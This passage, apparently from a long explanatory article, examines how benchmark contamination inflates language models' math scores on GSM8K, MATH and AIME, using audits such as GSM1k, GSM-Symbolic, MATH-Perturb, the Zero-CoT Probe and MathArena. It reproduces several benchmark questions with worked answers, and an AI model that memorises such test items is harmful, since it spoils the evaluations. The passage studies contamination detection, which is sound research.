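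The comparison with MathQA gave much larger figures, such as 36 points for Phi-2 and 39 for InternLM2-Math-7B. These are poor evidence of inflation because MathQA required an immediate answer in this test, while GSM8K lets a model write a chain of thought. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that small models trained to reason step by step had no chance to do so on MathQA. Reference models can correct for harder questions, but not for questions that test a different skill.

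Some of the answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote for the new questions will be wrong, but this affects all models alike and the curve largely corrects for it. Its questions may also be easier for models trained on similar text. That could be why Phi-2, whose relatives trained largely on text from other language models, had no significant inflation here despite its 6.3-point drop on GSM1k. Mistral-7B did have significant inflation here but dropped only 2.7 points on GSM1k, so neither audit alone is enough to determine how inflated these two models' scores are.

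### What a small gap in a strong model proves

A small gap is good evidence that a model can solve new grade-school problems about as well as its GSM8K score suggests, but poor evidence that it never saw the test.

Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the leading models' small gaps. The models' developers may have been more careful about leaks, or the models may have become good enough to solve new questions whether or not they had seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation, partly because Mistral Large showed no drop while most of Mistral's smaller models did, and it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from leaks.

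The arithmetic also makes leaks hard to detect in strong models. Suppose a model can solve a share a of new questions and has memorised the answers to a share f of the benchmark. If the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its benchmark score is

a + f(1 − a),

because memorisation helps only with questions it would otherwise have got wrong. If it has memorised half of the benchmark, a model that solves 50% of new questions scores 75%, a gap of 25 points. A model that solves 95% scores 97.5%, a gap of 2.5 points. At that level, the standard error of the difference between GSM8K and GSM1k is about 0.9 points, so the strong model could have memorised a third of GSM8K without a statistically significant gap.

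By 2024, the leading models were close to this ceiling. On Scale AI's leaderboard, where people read the answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6% on GSM1k and GPT-4o scored 95.7%. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. Contamination can't inflate the GSM8K scores of models this strong by much, and the benchmark is of little use for ranking them.

A small gap also does not show whether a model was trained on other GSM8K-style questions, since that training can raise its scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k. It does not show that the model is free of contamination on MATH or old competition papers either. Those questions are harder, so memorised answers can add much more to the score.

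## What happens when the numbers in a known question are changed?

Changing the numbers in existing questions is a cheaper way to get unseen questions than writing a whole new set like GSM1k.

In one GSM8K question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the task is to find how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9), or 14. A renumbered version might have 47 blocks, 62 animals, 28 rings and a total of 250, which makes the answer 250 − 137, or 113.

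Changing the numbers mainly detects memorised answers, because a model that had memorised the solution steps could still apply them to the new numbers. It can also lower the score of a model that never saw the question if the new arithmetic is harder, as 250 − 137 is harder than 62 − 48.

### GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A program filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 questions. The researchers tested 25 models, from small open-weight ones to OpenAI's o1-preview, using chain-of-thought prompts that included eight worked examples.

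The table compares some models' scores on the 100 original questions with their average scores on the 50 new sets. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across those sets.

| Model | Original questions | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% ± 3.6 | −11.6 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% ± 3.5 | −11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0% | 79.1% ± 3.0 | −7.9 |
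| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% ± 3.5 | −6.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% ± 3.4 | −5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% ± 1.8 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% ± 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% ± 2.9 | +0.6 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% ± 1.6 | +1.5 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that every model did worse on the new versions, but their chart measures the drops from scores on the full GSM8K test. Llama 3 8B Instruct and o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions than on the 100 original questions that the templates came from.

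The researchers also changed the names and the numbers separately for six models. Changing only the names made little difference, and five of the six models scored slightly higher. Changing only the numbers lowered the scores of four models by roughly 3 to 5 points. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but so would harder arithmetic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drops. They also propose a much stronger hypothesis, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. Part of their evidence comes from a version of the test with irrelevant details added. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Models often subtracted those five from the total, and scores on such questions fell by up to 65 points. These lower scores are weak evidence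 for or against contamination, because an irrelevant detail can mislead a model whether or not it has seen the original question.

### Noise and bigger numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* is still commonly cited, as the blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes, but its statistics overstate the certainty of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average score on the 50 new sets differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard error of that average is 3.0/√50, or 0.42 points, so the drop of 7.9 points is about 19 standard errors. But the original questions are also a single set of 100, and the model's scores on single sets have a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Its original score is therefore only 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and Mathstral's is only 1.7 above. The published test also found that o1-mini did significantly better on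 the new versions, with a p-value below 0.001.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models. They used a regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty, and resampled the 100 templates 2,000 times to see how much the result depended on which questions the set included. Only eight of the 20 models had a significant change at the 5% level, before any correction for testing 20 models. With so few templates, the test could easily miss a drop of a few points, so the other 12 models may have had real drops too.

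Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in the new versions tend to be larger, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. In Sophie's question, for example, the published template draws the number of bouncy balls from a range of 85 to 200, while the original answer is 14.

To measure the effect, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

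γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

Sophie's original question has the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, so γ, the sum of their base-10 logarithms, is 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79, or 5.1. For the renumbered version with a total of 250, γ is 7.3. With γ included in the regression, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

Other prompts helped separate arithmetic from the rest of the task. In one experiment, the models wrote a short Python program for each question, and a computer ran it. Phi-2's drop was no longer significant in this experiment, though it persisted when only the wording of the worked examples changed. Weak arithmetic therefore explains the drop better than memorised answers do.

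Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral except patterns learned from training data. But even these drops were significant only with the original prompt, and the researchers concede that models whose drops disappear under every other prompt may simply be very sensitive to format.

### Small changes to competition problems

A small edit to a MATH problem can change the method needed to solve it. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates edits that change the method from edits that keep it. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, both with new answers. The simple version, usually with new numbers, can be solved the same way as the original. The hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different, more difficult method.

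In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and second must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which is true of one-third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and about three of the ten wrong answers involved this mistake.

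All 18 models scored lower on the hard versions, by between 5 and 32 points. Most of that drop may not involve memory, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made these versions harder. They inspected 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude by hand, and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorisation, meaning that the model applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. A person who had practised the original problem might make the same mistake.

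The simple versions are more informative about contamination, especially because 164 of the problems came from MATH's training split and 115 from its test split. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Training split: original | Training split: simple version | Test split: original | Test split: simple version | Hard version (both splits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
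| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 26.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.1% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 63.5% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% | 57.3% | 67.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 78.5% |

When the problems were changed, MetaMath, an open model fine-tuned for mathematics, lost more than three-quarters of its score on those from the training split but nothing on those from the test split. Harder arithmetic can't easily explain the difference, since the same people changed both sets in the same way. The model had evidently memorised many answers from the training split.

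Averaged over all 18 models, the simple changes lowered accuracy by about 4 points on training-split problems and hardly at all on test-split problems. This suggests that, in early 2025, memorised answers to test questions added little to these models' MATH scores when they reasoned step by step. Single models are harder to judge, because a 5-point gap on the test split amounts to only six problems.

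In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues took 115 problems from the MATH test split and wrote a small program for each that picks random numbers and calculates the answer. They generated five new versions of each problem. All of the more than 30 models they tested did worse on the new versions, though stronger models generally lost less. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 92.5%, o3-mini from 97.4% to 92.5%, GPT-4o from 83.5% to 76.7%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 87.8% to 72.7%.

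These drops may overstate memorisation, because random numbers are less convenient than those in a contest problem. One original problem has a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is exactly 26 and the answer is 5/13. In a new version, the shorter sides are 16 and 10, so the longest side is √356 and the model has to give the answer as a rounded decimal, 0.85. Hong and colleagues say they controlled the difficulty by hand and saw no significant increase in calculation errors. Still, the people who changed the MATH-Perturb problems could choose numbers that worked out neatly, and most models did about as well on the changed problems from the test split as on the originals.

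### Swapping the answer with a given number

A newer approach, *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), hides one of the numbers in a question and supplies the old answer instead. Sophie's question would become "Sophie has 62 toys, including 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and 14 bouncy balls. How many building blocks does she have?" The new answer, 31, was in the original question, so the researchers don't have to calculate it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the questions in natural language and checked that each had a single solution.

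Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models released between 2023 and 2025, with ten attempts at each question. On GSM8K, 15 models did worse on the reversed questions and five did better. On MATH-500, seven did worse, 12 did better and one stayed the same.

| Model | GSM8K: original / reversed | MATH-500: original / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1% / 41.4% | 29.7% / 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% / 84.6% | 59.0% / 59.0% |
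| Qwen3-8B | 91.5% / 91.2% | 68.7% / 73.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.0% / 96.1% | 79.0% / 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 96.6% / 96.5% | 69.0% / 74.2% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B | 93.2% / 89.0% | 54.4% / 47.8% |

The stronger models mostly still did well on reversed grade-school questions. But reversal can make a question easier or harder, so a rise or fall does not measure score inflation. For instance, Gemma 3 12B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 14.3% to 46.4%, probably because many of the reversed problems were much easier.

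Models gave the old answer to the reversed question in 2.9% of responses on MATH-500 and 1.4% on GSM8K, but only 0.4% on AIME 2025, which is newer and so less likely to be in the training data. In one case, a model correctly calculated −1, then wrote that a length can't be negative and changed its answer to 20, the answer to the original problem. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorisation suggestive, not conclusive. It is weaker still because the reversed question includes the old answer as a given, so a model could copy it by mistake.

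### The Zero-CoT Probe

In all these tests, the models could write out their reasoning, so a strong model could solve both versions of a question whether or not it had memorised an answer. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem with the Zero-CoT Probe, which makes the model answer at once, without a chain of thought. The probe is meant to detect a memorised link from a question to its answer, which should remain even when the question is paraphrased.

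The probe needs a renumbered copy of the benchmark as its reference set. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrites each question with a new setting and new numbers of about the same size, then works out the new answer. Two other models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, must both confirm the answer. The table shows one GSM8K question in three forms, including a paraphrase that is used only to test the method.

| Form | Question in brief | Answer |
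|---|---|---|
| Original | Jack's 6 books make a stack 12 inches thick, at 80 pages an inch. How many pages does each have on average? | 160 |
| Paraphrased | Maria's 6 volumes make a pile 12 inches thick, at 80 pages an inch. How many pages does each have on average? | 160 |
| Renumbered | Emily's 5 notebooks make a stack 15 inches high, at 90 pages an inch. How many pages does each have on average? | 270 |

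Five students checked 100 questions from each benchmark whose numbers had been changed. They found one wrong answer in each set of 100 and judged more than 90% of the questions to be as hard as the originals.

The auditor prefills an open-weight model's reply with "The final answer is:" and an opening box, so the model has to give the answer next. For a closed model, the auditor adds an instruction to give only the final answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 followed this instruction at least 92.8% of the time, and their replies averaged fewer than 20 characters.

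Lan and colleagues then compare the original and renumbered questions on four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of immediate answers that are correct.
- Consistency is the share of immediate answers that match the answer the same model gives after reasoning. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers.
- First-token probability is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the correct answer.
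- All-token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, which is 1 divided by the perplexity of the answer.

Suppose a model splits "160" into three one-digit tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The first-token probability is 0.4, and the all-token probability is the cube root of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.54. These two measures require token probabilities, so the audit of the GPT models uses only accuracy and consistency.

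A model that can do the arithmetic should score equally well on the original questions and on versions with changed numbers. A higher score on the originals suggests that it has memorised answers.

### From a gap to a confidence score

The next step is to calculate how likely a gap this large would be if the model had no advantage on the original questions. For accuracy and consistency, Lan and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks only at pairs where the model gets just one version right. Suppose that in 500 pairs, a model gets only the original right 60 times and only the renumbered version right 36 times. If the model had no advantage on the originals, each of these 96 pairs would be equally likely to favor either version, and the chance of 60 or more favoring the original would be about 0.01. For the two probability measures, they use a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples.

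They then convert the p-value into a number they call contamination confidence. The conversion starts with a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another. If p is at most 1/e, or about 0.368, the largest Bayes factor in favour of contamination is

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p).

For larger p-values, B is 1. The confidence is

C = B / (B + 1).

For p = 0.01, ln p is −4.605, so −e · p · ln p is 2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605, or 0.125. That gives B = 7.99 and C = 7.99/8.99, or 0.889. A confidence of 0.5 means there is no evidence of contamination, and values near 1 mean the evidence is very strong.

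The formula assumes that contamination and no contamination were equally likely beforehand. It also uses the largest Bayes factor that the p-value allows, so 0.889 is an upper limit, and the actual probability of contamination could be considerably lower. The usual significance threshold of p = 0.05 corresponds to a confidence of only 0.71.

Lan and colleagues also present the confidence as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but the confidence depends heavily on the number of questions. In one of their experiments, a deliberately contaminated model scored 28% on the original questions and 18% on the versions with changed numbers. The confidence for this 10-point gap was 0.578 with 50 questions and 0.794 with 100.

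### Checks on known training data

Lan and colleagues tested the probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose developers say they trained them on the training splits of GSM8K and MATH. They took clean questions from GSM1k, which was released after both models' training cutoffs. The table gives some of the accuracies without a chain of thought.

| Model and questions | Original | Paraphrased | Renumbered |
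|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH training split | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH training split | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K training split | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

On the training splits, the confidence was near 1 on most measures, even for paraphrased questions, and never below 0.87. On GSM1k, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56, which indicates that renumbering by itself did not make grade-school problems much harder to solve without written steps.

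These models had trained on the original wording. To test a disguised leak more realistically, Lan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each question in half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The probe's confidence was close to 1 for the original questions in that half and between 0.55 and 0.64 for the other half. They also trained a Qwen3 model on a mixture of paraphrased and renumbered questions from science and finance, as a developer might do to evade the probe. The probe's confidence was still between 0.86 and 1, because the new numbers in the training data didn't match those in the hidden reference set.

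The gap disappeared when Qwen2.5-Math was allowed to reason. On the GSM8K training split, it then scored 95.8% on the original questions and 96.2% on the renumbered ones, and the confidence from accuracy fell to 0.5. Lan and colleagues conclude that reasoning hides memorisation. By the same figures, the memorised answers added nothing measurable to the model's ordinary score on these questions. The probe can therefore detect contamination that has not inflated the score, so its gaps should not be subtracted from a published score.

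### Verdicts on Qwen and GPT models

Lan and colleagues then audited four models on the GSM8K test split and MATH-500. The last three columns of the table give the confidence from three of the measures.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy: original / renumbered | Gap in points | From accuracy | From consistency | From all-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K | 29.72% / 28.05% | 1.7 | 0.617 | 0.816 | 0.998 |
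| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH-500 | 34.00% / 32.40% | 1.6 | 0.520 | 0.501 | above 0.998 |
| Qwen3 | GSM8K | 27.75% / 27.14% | 0.6 | 0.501 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3 | MATH-500 | 29.40% / 26.00% | 3.4 | 0.715 | 0.514 | above 0.998 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 55.65% / 52.99% | 2.7 | 0.855 | 0.790 | unavailable |
| GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 38.00% / 32.93% | 5.1 | 0.984 | 0.989 | unavailable |
| GPT-5.1 | GSM8K | 54.89% / 53.68% | 1.2 | 0.550 | 0.509 | unavailable |
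| GPT-5.1 | MATH-500 | 39.60% / 37.60% | 2.0 | 0.549 | 0.521 | unavailable |

They conclude that Qwen2.5-Math and GPT-4o are contaminated on both benchmarks, Qwen3 only on MATH-500, and GPT-5.1 on neither.

The accuracy gaps behind these verdicts are small, and for the Qwen models they would not have been enough to show contamination. Qwen2.5-Math's gap on MATH-500 is eight questions out of 500. The evidence against it comes from its token probabilities. The all-token probability of the correct answer was 0.330 on the original MATH-500 questions and 0.256 on the renumbered ones. On GSM8K, the two probabilities were closer, at 0.400 and 0.367. The MATH-500 probabilities are good evidence that both Qwen models were trained on many of the questions or close copies of them. A familiar style alone should not make a particular answer more likely, so training on similar questions is a less plausible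 explanation here than it was for CoDeC.

Convenient numbers could still explain part of the gap on MATH-500. Contest problems often have numbers that cancel neatly, which may help a model that has to answer immediately more than one that can write out its steps. GSM1k can't rule this out because it contains only grade-school problems. The clean half of Omni-MATH is a better comparison, and the confidence there was slightly above 0.5 on every measure, so a small effect of this kind is possible.

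For GPT-4o, the evidence is fairly strong on MATH-500 and weaker on GSM8K. A confidence of 0.855 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015, and the audit included 24 such tests, so one such result could be due to chance. Even if GPT-4o had memorised some GSM8K answers, this hardly raised its ordinary score, since it did almost as well on GSM1k when it could reason.

GPT-5.1 was slightly more accurate on the original questions of both benchmarks, and a test with 500 questions can easily miss a true gap of 2 points. Its low confidence therefore does not show that OpenAI had cleaned its training data. Lan and colleagues say they have no independent evidence of why GPT-5.1 differs from GPT-4o and are making no claim about what was in GPT-5.1's training data.

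## Do models score higher on old competition papers than on new ones?

Changing the numbers in a question leaves its method of solution the same, so a model that learned the method from a leaked solution still has an advantage. A new competition paper largely removes that advantage, because the organisers look for questions that have not appeared before. Auditors can test models on a competition as soon as it takes place and compare the results with scores on earlier papers, which students have discussed online for a year or more. If the papers are equally hard, higher scores on the old ones suggest contamination.

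Older competition papers do get into training data. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes a check of 135 AIME questions from 2022 to 2026 against DAPO, a public set of problems for training reasoning models. The check removed 53 questions that overlapped with DAPO and two that overlapped with validation data. It left only two of the 30 questions from 2022 and four of the 30 from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

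### How MathArena tests models

The best-known project of this kind is MathArena, a public leaderboard run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the research institute INSAIT in Sofia. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report testing more than 50 models on 162 questions from seven competitions. Of these, 130 were short-answer questions from AIME and three university contests: HMMT (Harvard and MIT), BRUMO (Brown) and CMIMC (Carnegie Mellon). The rest came from the US and international olympiads, which ask for proofs, and from Project Euler, a website of problems that usually require programming.

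Each model gets four attempts at every question, with the settings its developer recommends, and its score is the average of the four. A program compares the final answer with the official one, a language model marks it independently, and people review any disagreement. The team runs these tests between a few hours and a few days after a contest, and the leaderboard shows a warning next to any model released later. All the experiments in the paper cost about $2,000. One attempt at a whole competition cost an average of $4.83 with GPT-5 and $0.18 with Grok 4 Fast.

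Some of the scores in the table are for models released before the 2025 exams, so their developers could not have trained them on those papers.

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Top 1% of human participants | 84.4% | 66.8% |
| o1 (medium effort) | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 33.3% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 20.0% | 11.7% |
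| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 5.8% |

The best reasoning models could evidently solve new competition problems. That doesn't rule out inflated scores on older papers.

### Using students to adjust for difficulty

Some competition papers are harder than others, so a difference in a model's raw scores between years may reflect difficulty rather than contamination. ConStat uses other models' scores to correct for difficulty, but those models may be contaminated too. Balunovic and colleagues used students' results instead, assuming that an uncontaminated model should have the same standing among students each year.

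Suppose a student needed 60% to be in the top tenth on the 2025 paper but only 50% on the 2024 paper. A model that scores 60% on the 2025 paper should score about 50% on the 2024 paper. If it scores 65% instead, the estimated inflation is 15 points, although the raw gap between its two scores is only 5.

Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicted. The difference between 2024 and 2025 was much smaller on HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that AIME 2024 is significantly contaminated for most leading models, and suggest that HMMT is less affected because it is less prominent. They made no such comparison for BRUMO or CMIMC.

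QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, stood out most. The paper reports that its AIME 2024 score beat the prediction by "nearly 60%" and calls this extreme contamination. If that means 60 percentage points, the model must have scored around 90% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.3% on AIME 2025, unless students found the two exams very different in difficulty. The figure could also mean 60% more than predicted, or roughly 20 points, which would be much weaker evidence.

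The gap on AIME 2024 doesn't show that the questions were in the training data. It could also have arisen because developers used the benchmark, a popular test for reasoning models, to tune settings or choose between versions of a model. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination too.

The newsletter post *ai did well on the 2025 aime* (2025) was more reassuring. Published the week after the first of the two exam papers, it reported that the top models did about as well as on the 2024 exam, but it covered only 15 questions and did not adjust for difficulty. Its finding partly agrees with Balunovic and colleagues, who also say that reasoning models' results on older contests carried over well to new ones.

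### What can 30 questions show?

Suppose a model always solves half of a year's 30 AIME questions and never solves the other half. The standard error from the choice of questions is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091,

or about 9 points. For the difference between two years it is √(9.1² + 9.1²), or about 13 points. Even with no inflation, the two scores would differ by 15 points or more about a quarter of the time. The true uncertainty is probably a little smaller, because AIME papers generally run from easier to harder questions and so vary less than random draws would. Still, an excess of 10 to 20 points is weak evidence about any single model.

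More attempts at the same questions don't solve this problem. For a model that scores 50% on AIME 2025, MathArena gives a 95% interval of ±8.9 points, which is what the formula gives if four attempts at each of 30 questions count as 120 separate questions. The team later tested its intervals in a simulation that kept the questions fixed, and found that they contained the true score 96% of the time (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). The intervals therefore show how much a score would vary if the model were run on the same paper again. The score could vary about twice as much on a different paper. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on a training method, uses 50 attempts per question but still bases its significance tests on the number of questions.

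In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 five attempts at each AIME 2026 question. The model got 137 of 150 right, or 91.3%. Treating the attempts as independent would give a 95% interval of about 87% to 96%. Moon resampled whole questions instead and got a wider interval of 81% to 99%.

Dozens of models share the gap, but they all answered the same two papers, so one unusual paper could have shifted all their scores together. The adjustment using students' results corrects for this only if students and models find the same questions hard. Across MathArena's short-answer contests, models averaged 69% on number theory and 49% on combinatorics (counting arrangements). If five of 30 questions changed from number theory to combinatorics, the average score would fall by about 3 percentage points. A change like this could explain part of the excess on AIME 2024, but probably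 not all of it.

The online forum Art of Problem Solving is a larger source of dated questions. Mahdavi et al. (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, built the test LiveAoPSBench from its latest posts and found that models did significantly worse on newer questions. They suggest that models had seen the older ones in pretraining, though forum questions may also have become harder. Researchers auditing Qwen2.5 made a similar comparison using LiveMathBench, a set of recent contest questions.

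### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

A lower score on a new paper can also come from the way the test is run. *Token Budget Saturation* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, July 2026) compared the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model with a training cutoff of July 2024, on old and new AIME questions. The model could use at most 10,000 tokens per question.

| | 200 questions from 1983–2024 | 30 questions from 2025 |
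|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 58.5% | 36.7% |
| Share of questions with finished reasoning | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy when finished | 90.3% | 100% (11 of 11) |
| Accuracy when unfinished | 6.6% | 0% (0 of 19) |

The model scored 22 points lower on the 2025 questions, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors, only because it ran out of tokens more often. It got every 2025 question right when it finished its reasoning. Oladri and colleagues conclude that the new questions were probably harder or less familiar, and that memorised answers were not the main reason for the model's results, even though the gap looks like contamination.

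This explanation is plausible but doesn't rule out memorisation, because having memorised part of a solution could let a model finish in time. The papers also span four decades, and the mix of old questions may be easier. Oladri and colleagues attribute the 6.6% accuracy on unfinished old questions to partly memorised answers, but that is only about five correct answers out of 76. At the same rate, a model would get none of 19 questions right more than a quarter of the time. The model also always chose the most likely next token, which DeepSeek advises against because it can cause endless repetition.

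MathArena has had similar trouble with much stronger models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the phrase "think step by step" in the prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost perfectly on AIME 2026 but poorly on a harder set, where it kept reaching its token limit until the team changed a setting. A token limit that hardly matters on an easy paper can lower scores on a hard one, which makes the easy paper's scores look inflated.

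### New questions with old twins

Questions in a new competition paper can resemble ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research tool, to search for earlier versions of the 2025 questions. They found similar questions online for eight of the 30 AIME questions and one of the 30 HMMT questions.

Some of these are much closer than others. The first AIME question asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Someone had already asked on Quora for which bases this is true. In ordinary notation, b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must also divide 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. A model trained on a worked solution to the Quora question would only have to add the two bases.

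Another AIME question asks for the sum of all positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). Its match on a mathematics forum asks when n + 3 divides n² + 27. Both can be solved by taking remainders, but the answer to one doesn't help with the other. An n-gram search would probably miss both matches.

Balunovic and colleagues say the matches are mostly for easier questions and don't affect the overall results. That is reasonable for the strongest models, which would probably have solved those questions anyway, but less certain for the smallest ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 20%, or six correct answers, so help with even two or three questions would have mattered.

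Near-duplicates raise scores on the new paper, so inflation on the old one looks smaller than it is. The 2024 paper presumably also had some when it was new, which would cancel part of this effect.

### How long does a paper stay new?

A competition paper is a clean test only for models trained before the exam, and developers don't always publish a training cutoff. A provider could also update a closed model between the exam and the test, though Balunovic and colleagues consider this unlikely because retraining takes much longer than a few days.

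*SOD* (2026) and *USA* (2026), two papers on training smaller models, still described AIME 2025 as a recent exam that reduces the risk of contamination. It does so only for models trained before February 2025. By July 2026, Moon had chosen AIME 2026 instead because of signs that a Claude Sonnet model had memorized the 2025 questions. At low effort, the model answered two of them correctly in about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the questions in the same positions on the 2026 exam.

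Each question has 1,000 possible answers, so two lucky guesses are very unlikely. However, the model may have worked out an easy answer without writing any steps, and Moon treats the result as a warning sign, not as proof. Even the 2026 exam, held in February, came only just after the January training cutoff that Anthropic gave.

### Scores near the ceiling

By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, and the MathArena team concluded that the two contests no longer separated the leading models. Vals AI's leaderboard page, *AIME*, lists a top score of 98.13% in April 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a paper on automated proving, records MathArena's results as of September 18, 2026.

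| Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (30) | 100% | 100% |
| HMMT February 2026 (33) | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| Apex Shortlist (48) | 98.4% | 90.4% |
| Apex (12) | 80.2% | 81.3% |

As with GSM8K and GSM1k, comparing scores on old and new questions reveals little when scores are close to 100%, because a model that scores 97% on a new paper can score at most 3 points higher on an old one. Even a perfect score is imprecise. Claude Fable 5 answered all 30 AIME 2026 questions correctly in Moon's test, but the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 88% to 100%.

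The comparison remains useful for smaller models, which have more room to improve. For the leading models, MathArena has added harder tests, including research-level questions written in 2026. It also covers the 2026 US olympiad, which requires full proofs, so a memorised final answer is of little use. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on it.

Apex leaves more room for improvement but isn't a clean test for newer models. The team built it from 2025 contest problems that GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 all failed on every attempt. It dropped half of a late shortlist of 24 because the questions or their official solutions were faulty. The remaining 12 problems have been public since 2025, so the scores of around 80% in 2026 may reflect both greater ability and leaked solutions.

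## How did leaked MATH questions mislead research on reinforcement learning?

Contamination can also distort research that compares ways of training models. In 2025, many reinforcement learning researchers tested their methods on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models and measured the improvement with MATH-500. Some reported large gains from methods that used hardly any correct answers, and one team got large gains without using any.

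### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each question, and the program gives a reward of 1 to those with the correct final answer and 0 to the rest. In a popular version called GRPO, solution i then gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

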